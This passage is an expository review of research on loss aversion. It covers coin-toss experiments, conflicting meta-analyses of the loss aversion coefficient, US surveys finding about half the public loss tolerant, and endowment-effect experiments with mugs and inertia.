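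Zeif and Yechiam's participants refused an even toss for $10 only 36% of the time, while 76% of the Rotterdam students turned down an even toss for €10. This disagreement appears in the direct choices, before anyone has fitted a curve, so the more careful method is not the main reason for it. The Rotterdam students were tested in a laboratory, while Zeif and Yechiam's participants were online workers used to taking part in experiments. The students also made long series of similar choices without seeing any results, which Ert and Erev had found makes people look more loss averse. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters.

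### Heavier losses or a lean towards refusing

People may also refuse a toss because they dislike gambling in general, whatever the amounts. A simple model adds a fixed lean, b, to the value of the toss:

willingness to accept = b + gain − λ × loss.

A positive b is a lean towards playing, and a negative b is a lean towards refusing. Take a toss that wins $20 or loses $10. Someone with a λ of 2.2 and no lean refuses it, because 20 − 22 = −2. Someone with a λ of 1 and a lean of −$12 also refuses it, because −12 + 20 − 10 = −2. If both amounts are ten times larger, the first person still refuses but the second accepts.

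A fixed lean can also make λ seem to change with the stakes. Suppose someone has a λ of 1.3 and a lean of $4 towards playing. With a possible gain of $6, she will risk up to (4 + 6)/1.3 ≈ $7.70, so the list method gives her a λ of about 0.78. With a gain of $40 it gives about 1.18, and with a gain of $100 it gives 1.25. Her measured λ rises with the stakes, similar to what Zeif and Yechiam found, although her actual λ stays at 1.3. They mention that their participants may have found the option "get 0" unattractive, which would create such a lean.

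Researchers have had trouble estimating the fixed lean and λ separately. Walasek and Stewart included a lean in their original analysis, but Walasek, Mullett and Stewart report that estimates of the two are highly correlated, so choices alone do not reliably show how much each contributes to a person's refusals. In correspondence that the reply describes, André and de Langhe proposed a way to separate them for groups. If people weigh losses more heavily, they should refuse more often as both amounts grow, while a fixed lean should not have this effect. On the shared tosses, refusals rose with the stakes at the same rate in every group. If that test is sound, changing the range altered the lean but not λ.

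Response times can help distinguish a prior lean towards refusal from a heavier weighting of losses. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about a toss until it reaches one of two limits, and then accepts or refuses. A lean that exists before the person considers the amounts puts the starting point closer to refusal. This produces many quick refusals but has less influence on slow decisions, because the evidence has had time to outweigh it. Weighing losses more heavily changes the speed and direction in which the evidence moves, so it affects the decision for as long as the person is considering the toss.

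## Two meta-analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Two meta-analyses of λ produced very different estimates. Brown and colleagues (2024) put the average at 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) put it at 1.31 in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*. If value is proportional to money, someone with a λ of 1.31 would accept a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, but someone with a λ of 1.955 would refuse it.

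### What Brown and colleagues collected

Brown and colleagues looked for every empirical paper that estimates a loss aversion coefficient, whatever its field or method. In the summer of 2017 they searched the Web of Science database and found 1,547 results. They ruled out 910 from their titles and abstracts and read the rest. They also looked for working papers and asked for more on an economists' mailing list. They ended up with 150 papers, 20 of them unpublished, containing 607 estimates. About half the studies were laboratory experiments, and about half used people at universities. Other studies used data from stock markets, television game shows and transport surveys, and one studied monkeys.

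Brown and colleagues left out most experiments that compare the price people demand for an object with the price they would pay for it. It is possible to calculate a λ from the two prices, but many of the experimenters had not set out to estimate one, and Brown and colleagues did not want to add their own assumptions.

The 607 estimates are of three kinds. Some researchers estimate a single λ from all the choices in a study, as if one person had made them. Others estimate a λ for each participant and report the mean, the median or, in 85 cases, both.

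The estimates also come from different formulas. Counting each of those 85 cases once leaves 522 estimates. Of these, 302 use a power curve for value, 73 treat value as proportional to money, and 53 use an exponential curve. In 112 of the power-curve estimates, the exponents for gains and losses can differ, so λ depends on the unit of money.

### Weighting the estimates

An estimate's standard error (SE) measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. If every study measured the same true λ, the best average would weight each estimate by 1/SE². An estimate with an SE of 0.1 would then count 25 times as much as one with an SE of 0.5.

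Brown and colleagues let the true λ differ between estimates. In their simplest model, these true values vary around an overall average with a standard deviation of τ, and each estimate gets a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²). They estimate τ at about 0.75, so precision has little effect on an estimate's weight until the standard error is large. The more precise estimate in the example counts only 1.4 times as much as the other.

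The model also pulls each estimate towards the overall average, estimated at 1.81. A reported λ of 4 with a standard error of 0.75 moves halfway, to about 2.9. With a standard error of 0.1, it would move only to 3.96.

This version treats the 607 estimates as independent, although two papers with data from many countries contributed 53 each, together more than a sixth of the data. The preferred, hierarchical model therefore adds a level, in which estimates vary around their paper's average and the papers' averages vary around the overall one. Suppose one paper reports ten estimates of 1.2 and another reports a single estimate of 2.0. Averaging the 11 estimates gives 1.27, but averaging the two papers gives 1.6. The hierarchical model is closer to the second method, although it gives somewhat less weight to a paper whose average is uncertain.

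To fit the data better, the preferred model also allows for occasional estimates far from the others in the same paper, and it describes the papers' averages with a log-normal curve, which stays above zero and has a long tail of high values. The overall mean rises to 1.955. Switching to the log-normal curve without grouping the estimates by paper gives only 1.83, so most of the rise comes from the grouping, which means that papers with many estimates must have tended to report lower ones.

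The interval from 1.82 to 2.10 reflects uncertainty about the average λ. Individual papers vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in the model. If paper averages follow a log-normal distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of 1.955, about 95% of them would fall between 0.9 and 3.8, and the median would be about 1.83.

### Why the mean of individual values is high

The typical λ in the data depends on which kind of estimate researchers reported:

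| Kind of estimate | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One λ for the pooled sample | 286 | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| Mean of individual λs | 159 | 2.95 | 2.18 |
| Median of individual λs | 162 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| All | 607 | 2.18 | 1.79 |

The rows come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain part of this. The 85 cases with both a mean and a median are a better test, because both figures describe the same people. In those cases, the means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71, and the mean is larger in 80 of the 85.

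The main reason is that λ is a ratio, which cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. In the earlier example, two people with λs of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. If an analyst measures how heavily a gain counts relative to a loss, the same two people score 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25. The pair therefore looks loss averse on the first measure and loss tolerant on the second. Averaging the logarithms of the λs avoids this contradiction, because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 average zero, which corresponds to a λ of 1.

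The more individual λs vary, the more the mean exceeds the median. If λ follows a log-normal distribution and the standard deviation of log λ is s, the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, which is 1.13 times when s is 0.5 and 1.65 times when s is 1. Errors in measuring each person's λ increase s, as do real differences between people. An experiment with few questions or careless participants can therefore produce a higher mean λ even if its participants are no more loss averse than those in other experiments.

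Weighting reduces this problem, since high means usually have large standard errors, but does not remove it. When Brown and colleagues fitted the preferred model to each kind of estimate separately, they got 2.40 for means of individual values, 1.84 for pooled samples and 1.73 for medians. The headline figure of 1.955 combines all three.

### What other features of a study explain

Brown and colleagues also used a meta-regression, which estimates how λ differs between studies with different features. Their baseline is a laboratory experiment that uses university participants and hypothetical money and reports the mean of individual λs. The predicted λ for this baseline is 1.99, with an interval from 1.58 to 2.42. Reporting the median instead lowers the prediction by 0.27, and reporting a single λ for the pooled sample lowers it by 0.36.

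Most other study features made little reliable difference to λ. Estimates were higher in field experiments, by about 0.55, and in samples from the general population, by about 0.17, but the intervals for both differences include zero. Studies with real money had λs only 0.06 lower than studies with hypothetical money, which is reassuring for the many experiments in which participants could not lose real money. The shape of the value function also made little difference.

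All the features together explained 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Part of the rest may come from features that Brown and colleagues did not record, such as the size of the stakes and the ranges of gains and losses. Unequal ranges can raise λ when it is measured with a list of coin tosses.

### Refitting one model to the original choices

Walasek and colleagues included far fewer studies but reanalysed the participants' original choices. They used only published experiments on mixed gambles for which these data were available. This left 17 articles, from which they obtained 19 estimates.

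Walasek and colleagues fitted the same version of prospect theory to every data set instead of using the λs reported in the articles. This version uses the same power for gains and losses, so λ doesn't depend on the unit of money. Any choice of power and λ implies a probability for each possible decision, and they chose the values that made the participants' actual decisions most probable. They then combined the 19 results in a random-effects average, the same general approach as the simplest model of Brown and colleagues.

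Refitting removes any effect of the original researchers trying several formulas and reporting the one that gave the most striking λ. However, Walasek and colleagues had to leave out experiments in which each question depended on earlier answers, because they worried that such questions would distort the fitting. This excluded methods such as the one Abdellaoui and colleagues used.

Zeif and Yechiam report that the interval around 1.31 has a lower limit of 1.1, and that only six of the 19 estimates were significantly above 1. If the interval is roughly symmetric, its upper limit is about 1.5, well below 1.82. The other 13 estimates do not each show an absence of loss aversion, because a study with a true λ of 1.3 and a standard error of 0.2 would usually fail to reach significance. Still, a much larger share of estimates were significantly above 1 in Brown and colleagues' larger collection: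 305 of the 419 whose standard errors were reported or could be calculated.

The 19 data sets come from different sets of gambles, so using a common formula does not make the experiments comparable. The doubts about λ that the same three authors raised in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* therefore apply to their own average of 1.31 as well as to 1.955.

### Loss aversion in brand choice

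An earlier meta-analysis covered shopping instead of gambles. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Product Choice* (Neumann and Böckenholt, 2014) combined 109 estimates from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. In these studies, paying more than a reference price is a loss and paying less is a gain, and λ compares how strongly shoppers respond to each.

Like the preferred model of Brown and colleagues, theirs allowed for variation both within and between studies. They worked with the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself. Their basic model gave a λ of 1.49, and adding controls for differences between studies raised it to 1.73. Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of very high values, so the closest counterpart in the larger data set is the median paper's λ of about 1.83.

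Brown and colleagues note that the controls explained nearly all the variation in Neumann and Böckenholt's data, perhaps because the studies were so similar. λ was lower when the reference price was external (such as one displayed in the shop) than when it was internal (such as one the shopper remembered). It was also lower in models that allowed for differences between shoppers.

Ignoring those differences can make shoppers look loss averse when they aren't. Shoppers who care a lot about price tend to buy when things are cheap, so they remember low prices and see many ordinary prices as losses. Other shoppers remember higher prices and see more gains. An analyst who treats all shoppers as the same will find a strong response to losses and a weak response to gains, even if each shopper responds equally to both.

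### Selective publication

If researchers or journals favour results that show loss aversion, the average published estimate will be too high. A common check is a funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its standard error. Without selective publication, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average. If studies that estimate λ near 1 tend to stay unpublished, the plot will have a gap where the low, imprecise estimates should be.

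In the plot Brown and colleagues drew, many of the imprecise estimates are high and very few are low. They attribute part of this asymmetry to whether an estimate is a mean or a median, since medians show less of it. The plot would also be lopsided because λ can't go below zero. But they report reaching the same conclusions with the logarithm of λ, which has no lower limit, so the limit at zero is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

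The plot also has a cluster of precise estimates well below the average. Brown and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that λ cannot go below zero, so low λs have small standard errors. They reject the alternative, that the true λ is between 0.8 and 1 and journals publish imprecise studies only when they find something higher, because the cluster appears only among estimates whose standard errors came directly from the papers. Editors would have no reason to be biased only towards those studies.

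Their argument depends on 192 estimates that lacked a reported standard error, and these are weak evidence. For 124 of them, Brown and colleagues predicted the standard error mainly from λ itself, so these estimates cannot provide an independent test of how precision relates to λ. For another 64, they calculated it from the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The 2021 version of the paper multiplies this range by 1.35 to get a standard deviation, but for a normal distribution it should be divided by 1.35. If they applied the formula as printed, these standard errors are about 1.8 times too large, which alone would make precise estimates look scarcer in this group.

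A more direct check compares published papers with unpublished ones. The predicted λ was roughly 1.7 in unpublished papers, about 0.27 lower than in published ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Neumann and Böckenholt also found lower values in unpublished studies. Brown and colleagues treat 1.7 as a lower bound because, they argue, the true average must lie between the published and unpublished figures. This would be right if the unpublished papers were a fair sample of all unpublished research, but some researchers who find no loss aversion may never write a paper.

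Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments, so selective publication could also have raised their figure of 1.31. Selective publication explains the gap only if it was worse in the larger collection or worked mainly through the choice of formula, an effect that refitting removes.

### How much of the gap is explained

The two averages differ by about 0.65. The meta-regression roughly indicates how much of this gap comes from the kinds of studies and summaries included. Its baseline already resembles the experiments that Walasek and colleagues used, except that it reports the mean of individual λs. Replacing that mean with a median or a pooled estimate lowers the predicted λ from 1.99 to between 1.6 and 1.7, which accounts for roughly half of the gap.

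A difference of about 0.3 remains. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that the two teams' results differ because the teams covered different literatures, tasks and versions of prospect theory, but do not measure how much each contributes. Much of the remaining difference may also be due to chance, since the baseline prediction is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

Averaging the λs originally reported in the 17 articles could help explain the remaining difference. If that average is also about 1.3, the choice of studies explains the difference. If it is closer to 1.7, refitting the data must have lowered the estimates. Even then, it would be unclear which figure was better, because the model used for refitting could be too simple for some data sets and the original models too flexible.

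Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. *Loss aversion is not robust: A re-meta-analysis* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2025) cites Brown and colleagues and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

The usual figure of 2.25 for λ is above the intervals from both main meta-analyses. For choices between gambles, a typical λ somewhere between 1.3 and 1.8 fits the evidence better. Even with a precise average, we would not know how many people are loss averse. The median λ could be 1.3 in a population where almost everyone weighs losses slightly more than gains, or in one where a large minority weighs gains more than losses.

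## Surveys of the US population: half of people lean the other way

In eleven studies that estimated λ for each participant, mostly with students, about a third of participants were loss tolerant. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the US public is loss tolerant.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for the study in 2015, surveyed the same sample again about six months later, and surveyed 1,000 adults in 2020. The samples were representative of the population, so they included people with little education, whom laboratories and online research sites often miss. Participants earned points they could exchange for gift cards or cash. The average payment in 2020 was about $10.

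### A bet that loses money on average

In the 2020 survey, everyone chose between getting nothing and tossing a coin to win $10 or lose $12. The toss loses $1 on average. Someone whose value function uses the same exponent, ρ, for gains and losses should accept only if

λ < (10/12)^ρ,

which is below 1 for any positive ρ. Accepting is therefore a sign of loss tolerance even if we don't know how much the person's curve bends.

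Chapman and colleagues gave the same choice to 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh and asked 87 experts to predict what both groups would do. They also offered a choice between a 50% chance of $15 and a sure $5.90, where no loss was possible.

| Choice | Public | Students | Experts' prediction for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss to win $10 or lose $12, over nothing | 60% | 28% | 30% |
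| 50% chance of $15, over a sure $5.90 | 39% | 49% | 56% |

The experts predicted that 31% of the students would take the first bet, which was nearly right, but they wrongly expected the public to behave the same way. Only 10% of the experts said they would take that bet themselves. A general taste for gambling can't explain the public's choices, because the public was more cautious than the students when no loss was possible.

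### Choosing each question from the previous answers

The surveys estimated each person's λ using a method called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). It starts by treating every λ between 0.1 and 4.5 as equally likely, along with a range of exponents. Each answer raises the probability of the values that fit it and lowers the probability of the rest. A computer then selects the next question by calculating which would be most informative.

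As a simplified example, suppose λ can only be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, value is proportional to money, and people choose against their own preferences 10% of the time. A toss that wins $10 or loses $7 is a good first question, because people with the two lower values should accept it and the others should refuse. If the person accepts, the probability of each lower value rises from 25% to 45%, and that of each higher value falls to 5%. The next question should separate 0.5 from 1, so it could be a toss that wins $10 or loses $14. If the person accepts again, the probability that their λ is 0.5 rises to 88%. No answer rules out a value, so later answers can correct for a careless answer.

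The second question in the example has a negative average payoff. A test needs such bets to detect loss tolerance, because when the possible gain G is larger than the possible loss L, a person should accept if λ is below (G/L)^ρ, which is always above 1. Accepting therefore doesn't distinguish a λ of 1.1 from a λ of 0.4. An earlier general-population study by von Gaudecker and co-authors used 56 gambles, none with a negative average payoff, and reported a median λ of 2.38.

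The full version of DOSE had 20 questions, some with only gains, some with only losses and some with both. A shorter version had ten. These were the shares of people with an estimated λ below 1:

| Survey of the public | Questions | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 57% | 32% |
| 2020, same people | 10 | 47% | 22% |
| 2015 | 10 | 55% | 16% |

The procedure starts from an average λ of 2.3, so ten answers may not be enough to bring the estimate below 1 for someone who is only slightly loss tolerant. This could explain why the loss-tolerant share was lower when the same people answered fewer questions. The raw choices also show loss tolerance. In the 20-question version, almost two-thirds of the public took at least one bet whose possible loss was larger than its possible gain, and nearly 40% took one whose possible loss was more than twice the possible gain.

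### Who is loss tolerant

Cognitive ability, which the 2020 survey measured with nine reasoning problems, predicted λ better than income, education, age or sex did. The correlation was only 0.20, but people in the lowest third for cognitive ability accepted 60% of the mixed bets with a negative average payoff, compared with 35% in the highest third. The highest third also turned down about a third of the favourable mixed bets, so they did not simply follow the average payoff.

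This helps explain why students look different from the public. Among members of the public under 35 with a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, almost the same share as in the student sample.

Loss-tolerant people had recently gambled more, both in casinos or online and on lottery tickets and scratch cards. They also kept a larger share of their financial assets in the stock market, although this link was statistically significant only among people with at least $1,000 in assets. They had fewer assets overall and were more likely to have had a recent financial shock, such as losing a job. These links were small. For example, people whose λ was one standard deviation higher gambled about 0.12 standard deviations less.

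Chapman and colleagues can't tell whether loss tolerance leads people to take risks that turn out badly, or whether people get used to losses after suffering several. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) found that business owners and managers in a competitive industry were more loss averse the longer their experience of the market, the opposite of what the second explanation would predict. Among these owners and managers, 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had a λ above 3.

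Individual estimates of λ were moderately stable. Estimates taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.38, and 71% of the people who were loss tolerant the first time were loss tolerant again. If the two results had been unrelated, about half would have been loss tolerant again.

### Other explanations for the result

Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because someone who answers at random takes the $10/$12 bet half the time, so random answers could not raise the share of acceptances to 60%. About 90% of the public sample passed all three attention checks, and 53% of them were loss tolerant. Tiredness is also unlikely to explain the result, because loss tolerance was more common when the 20 questions came early in the survey (62%) than late (53%).

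A more serious objection is that the experimenters gave each participant points worth $15 before the 20 questions to cover any losses. Participants might therefore have seen the $10/$12 bet as a choice between a sure $15 and an even chance of $25 or $3, with no loss involved. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) found that most of their student participants did treat losses this way.

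But that way of thinking should have made people refuse, because the average of $25 and $3 is $14, less than the $15, and 90% of the public were risk averse in the survey. A model that adds the $15 to every outcome correctly predicted 59% of the choices in the 20-question version and 54% in the ten-question version. A model that measures gains and losses from zero correctly predicted 74% and 91%.

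People may still have seen the losses as losses but minded them less because they had only just received the money. The students received the same points and mostly refused the bet, so this effect would have to be much stronger in the public. One difference is that the students received their winnings as a gift card within two weeks, while the public's went into YouGov accounts, where points can build up over years. Chapman and colleagues checked whether this mattered by looking at people who already had 55,000 to 100,000 points, and so had good reason to treat points as cash. The results were very similar.

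They also tried other reference points, such as the average payoff of the bet. Between 41% and 73% of people were loss tolerant, depending on the reference point and the version of the questions. When they gave each person the reference point that best fitted that person's choices, the range was 43% to 65% with 20 questions and 38% to 49% with ten, depending on how they handled ties. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that about half of people are loss tolerant than the claim that most are.

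The wording of the choice may matter too. On one set of price lists, people chose between getting nothing and a toss with a fixed gain and a varying loss, and 54% of the public and 35% of the students were loss tolerant. On another set, they compared a mixed toss with a range of sure amounts, and the shares were 42% and 23%. This fits the idea that some people dislike the option of getting nothing, which was the alternative to every mixed bet in DOSE. A preference for playing can look like a low λ, but it would have to be strong to explain some of the choices. On one list, 22% of people preferred a toss to win $4 or lose $10 to getting nothing. That toss loses $3 on average, so a neutral person would take it only if playing were worth more than $3 to them.

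The stakes in all these questions were small. The finding that half the public is loss tolerant may not apply to sums much larger than $10, because hardly anyone in the US surveys by Mrkva and colleagues accepted an even coin toss for $100.

### When opposite responses cancel out

If some people are loss averse and others loss tolerant, they may react to the same change in opposite ways. For example, if a change makes three-quarters of people 8 percentage points more likely to do something and the rest 24 points less likely, the average effect is zero even though everyone responded.

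Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, looked for this problem in tests of Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory, in which the reference point is what a person expects to get. They ran two experiments with 1,524 participants in total, each time estimating every person's λ before changing what people expected. About a quarter of the participants were loss tolerant, which the paper calls "gain-seeking".

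In the first experiment, 500 people in San Diego transcribed rows of blurry Greek text for money. They stated how many rows they would do at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. According to the theory, loss-averse people should do less work when pay is uncertain, because they dread the low rate more than they look forward to the high one, and gain-seeking people should do more. Of the 453 people with usable answers, 29% had a λ below 1, but only 11% were significantly gain-seeking, and half could not be told apart from neutral.

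The participants then chose how much to work when there was a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum however much they did. In the high-expectations version, the fixed sum was $20 nine times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time. In the low-expectations version, these odds were reversed. Under the theory, the reward for an extra row is multiplied by

1 + 0.4(λ − 1) with high expectations, and 1 − 0.4(λ − 1) with low expectations.

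For someone with a λ of 2, these are 1.4 and 0.6, so high expectations should make them work harder. For someone with a λ of 0.5, they are 0.8 and 1.2, so high expectations should make them work less hard. A neutral person should not respond to expectations.

On average, people chose to do about 26% more work in the high-expectations version, and the increase was larger for people with a higher λ. Contrary to the theory's prediction, gain-seeking people also worked slightly more.

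The second experiment involved 1,024 people in Bonn. Participants received an object, such as a thermos, and could ask to swap it for another, such as a picnic mat. In one group, the experimenters always followed the person's choice. In the other, they forced a swap half the time regardless of the choice. Someone in that group who asked to keep the thermos might still end up with the mat, while asking to swap guaranteed the mat. This should make loss-averse people more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing.

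In both groups, 38% of people asked to swap, so the risk of a forced swap had no average effect. But the effect differed with λ. Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated the change in the share of people asking to swap as

−0.34 + 0.22λ,

which is a fall of 23 percentage points at a λ of 0.5 and a rise of 10 points at a λ of 2. The effect is zero at a λ of about 1.5, which happens to be the sample's average. The theory puts the crossing point at 1, so expectations may not be the only thing that sets the reference point. Still, anyone who had looked only at the average would have concluded that expectations made no difference.

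A person's λ may also vary between kinds of decision. The people in the work experiment chose between money lotteries too, and their λs from the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.09. The λ from the lotteries did not predict how expectations changed a person's effort.

### Differences between countries

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All Over the Map*, tested 2,939 students in 30 countries with real payments and estimated an overall λ of 1.94. λ tended to be higher in poorer countries but varied more between individuals than between countries. Their model implies that 94% of people have a λ between 1 and 5, so at most 6% are loss tolerant. However, only one of the 28 gambles was mixed, so each person's λ depends heavily on a single list of choices. Students with better grades had slightly lower λs, whereas in the US surveys λ was higher among people with greater cognitive ability.

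The two largest comparisons reach different conclusions about why countries differ. Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, surveyed 53 countries and found higher loss aversion in cultures that are more individualistic and in those that accept greater inequalities of power. In a 2018 outline of their survey, country figures for loss aversion range from about 1, in Luxembourg and Tanzania among others, to 7.5 in Georgia. L'Haridon and Vieider found that the same kind of cultural scores explained almost nothing about risk preferences, while national income explained a good deal.

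### What a single λ gets wrong

Researchers still use one λ to represent people in general. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with a human benchmark of 2.25, with a range of 2.00 to 2.50. It lists the sample behind 2.25 as 300 people, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had 25. The range describes differences between studies and excludes everyone who is neutral or loss tolerant.

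A model with a single λ predicts that everyone will make the same choice, apart from random error. It predicts that everyone refuses the $10/$12 toss if λ is 2.25, and that everyone accepts it if λ is 0.8 and value is proportional to money. Neither prediction matches a population in which 60% accept, and adding random error to fit that figure would not show which people accept.

An average λ can be enough if only the total value matters and everyone bears the same losses. Suppose two people value gains equally but have λs of 0.5 and 2. If each loses $10, the total loss in value is 5 + 20 = 25, the same as for two people with a λ of 1.25. But if only the second person loses $10, the loss in value is 20, while the average λ gives 12.5. The same problem arises when a training loss uses one λ for all users and some get more bad replies than others. Taking that λ from experiments with students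 adds another error, because for small bets like those in the US surveys, it would treat about half the public as loss averse when they lean the other way.

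## Mugs, feelings and learning: losses outside gambles

Someone who rates a language model's reply has no money at stake and has already read the reply. Even an accurate λ for coin tosses might therefore not describe how they weigh bad replies against good ones. Research on prices, feelings, learning and customer satisfaction covers situations that don't involve a gamble, or where people have to discover the odds for themselves.

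### Selling and buying a mug

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more highly once you own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested it with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). In the first experiment, they gave mugs that sold for $6 to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell, and the other students marked whether they would buy with their own money.

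The seating decided who got a mug, so owners and non-owners should have liked the mugs equally on average, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds of trading, the students made four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, in amounts that differed from student to student. They made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly as many as economic theory predicted. So they understood the rules, and the effort of trading did not put them off.

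Loss aversion can explain the gap if owners see selling as losing a mug. But buyers also give something up, namely money. To separate the two, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers, who owned no mug and picked between receiving a mug and receiving cash at each price. These were the median values:

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
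| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, going home with either a mug or cash. If loss aversion is the only difference between them, and a mug is worth m to a chooser, a seller should ask for λm. A buyer who counts money spent as a loss should offer m/λ. Under these assumptions, λ was about 2.3 and 2.0 for giving up mugs, but only about 1.1 and 1.75 for giving up money.

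The ratio of selling to buying prices can therefore include loss aversion twice. If λ were 1.6 for both mugs and money, sellers would ask for about 2.6 times what buyers offer. An analyst who took this ratio as λ would greatly overestimate λ.

The result also depends on how the model treats ownership. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, review the evidence using a model in which a mug has an ordinary value as well as a value as a gain or loss. If η is the weight on gains and losses relative to ordinary value, the ratio of the sellers' price to the choosers' price is

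(1 + ηλ) / (1 + η).

With an η of 1, a ratio of 2 implies a λ of 3.

Knetsch found a similar effect in 1989 without using money. He gave one class mugs and another class chocolate bars, then let the students swap. In the class that started with mugs, 89% ended up with a mug, compared with 10% in the class that started with chocolate. In a third class, which chose freely, 56% picked the mug. Ericson and Fuster point out that researchers can learn little about the size of the effect from such experiments, because a slight preference for what you already have is enough to decide a close choice.

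### Whether the procedure creates the gap

In many later experiments, researchers asked people to state a price and then drew the actual price at random. A seller sells the mug at the random price if it is at least as high as the one they stated, and otherwise keeps the mug. Sellers do best by stating what the mug is worth to them. Someone who values it at $5 but asks for $7 gains nothing from the exaggeration, and misses a good sale if the random price is $6. But people who are used to haggling may still ask for too much when selling and offer too little when buying.

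Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap*, tried to remove such misunderstandings. They trained participants in the pricing method, gave them paid practice with lottery tickets, and kept their decisions anonymous. Across three experiments with 74 people in total, the gap for mugs disappeared. Buyers offered slightly more than sellers asked, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plott and Zeiler concluded that the usual gap comes from misunderstanding the task, not from a basic feature of people's preferences.

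Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) also found no gap for mugs with this procedure, but they found a persistent one for the lottery tickets. Plott and Zeiler's own practice data also showed this gap. Plott and Zeiler (2010) had replied to a draft of the criticism in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, objecting that the lotteries were only for training and that many of the prices people gave for them were irrational.

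According to Ericson and Fuster, Isoni and colleagues also ran a version of the original mug procedure in which they paid everyone a fee for turning up. They found no significant gap in that version either, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that training removed the gap. Isoni and colleagues suggest that buyers spend more freely when they have just received money, whereas the buyers in 1990 had to use their own.

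Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, repeated Plott and Zeiler's training and practice rounds and still found the gap for mugs, even among participants who never made a clearly bad choice in the practice lotteries. This is difficult to explain if misunderstanding is the main cause, although someone can price lotteries sensibly and still price a mug as if bargaining.

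Small changes in procedure can bring the gap back. Koh and Wong, whose work Ericson and Fuster also review, found a large gap when buyers did not have the mug in front of them and the instructions described selling more explicitly as a loss. If people's reference points depend on such details, loss aversion could still be the cause, but the ratio of prices would not be a stable measure of it.

The economist John List also ran swapping experiments at sports-card shows and found that inexperienced traders were reluctant to swap, while the most experienced were not. This might be because people who mind losses less trade more, so he later recruited 60 people and paid half of them to trade more over six months. The share of this group who agreed to swap rose from 10% to more than 50%, while in the other group it stayed below 25%. Experience may have reduced their reluctance, but they may also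 have guessed that List wanted them to swap, since he had been paying them to trade.

### Inertia instead of loss aversion

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that much of the evidence reflects inertia, meaning that people leave things as they are when they have no clear preference. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, describes the experiments behind this argument. In one, Gal asked people to imagine owning a quarter minted in one city and being able to exchange it for one minted in another. They preferred to keep the one they had, although the exchange would cost them nothing. Gal and Rucker later got the same result with hypothetical $20 bills.

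Collins does not find this convincing, because even a pointless exchange takes some effort. In other research that Gal cited, people did trade identical goods when offered a nickel to do so. But Collins thinks inertia might be stronger with mugs and chocolate, whose value is less clear. Someone who thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $6 might pay no more than $3 for it and refuse to sell it for less than $6. Their selling price would then be double their buying price without any loss aversion.

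Gal and Rucker then compared decisions in which people had to act whether they were keeping something or acquiring it. They asked some people what they would pay to have their phone repaired, and others what they would pay to get a repaired phone. They also asked how far people would drive to fetch a notebook they had left behind, or to get a new one. The answers were much the same in both cases. The questions were hypothetical, though, so nobody faced an actual loss.

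They also gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. Most people kept their item when asked whether they wanted to exchange it. When everyone had to choose one of the two, about the same share chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins finds this more persuasive, but notes that asking for an active choice may have changed the reference point as well as removing inertia.

Inertia explains the results for mug choosers less well. Sellers and choosers both had to answer at every price, yet sellers valued the mug at least twice as much as choosers did. Uncertainty about the mug's value does not explain this well either. Choosers had no mug to hold on to, so their prices could have fallen anywhere in the uncertain range, but in the first of the two experiments they were almost identical to the buyers' prices.

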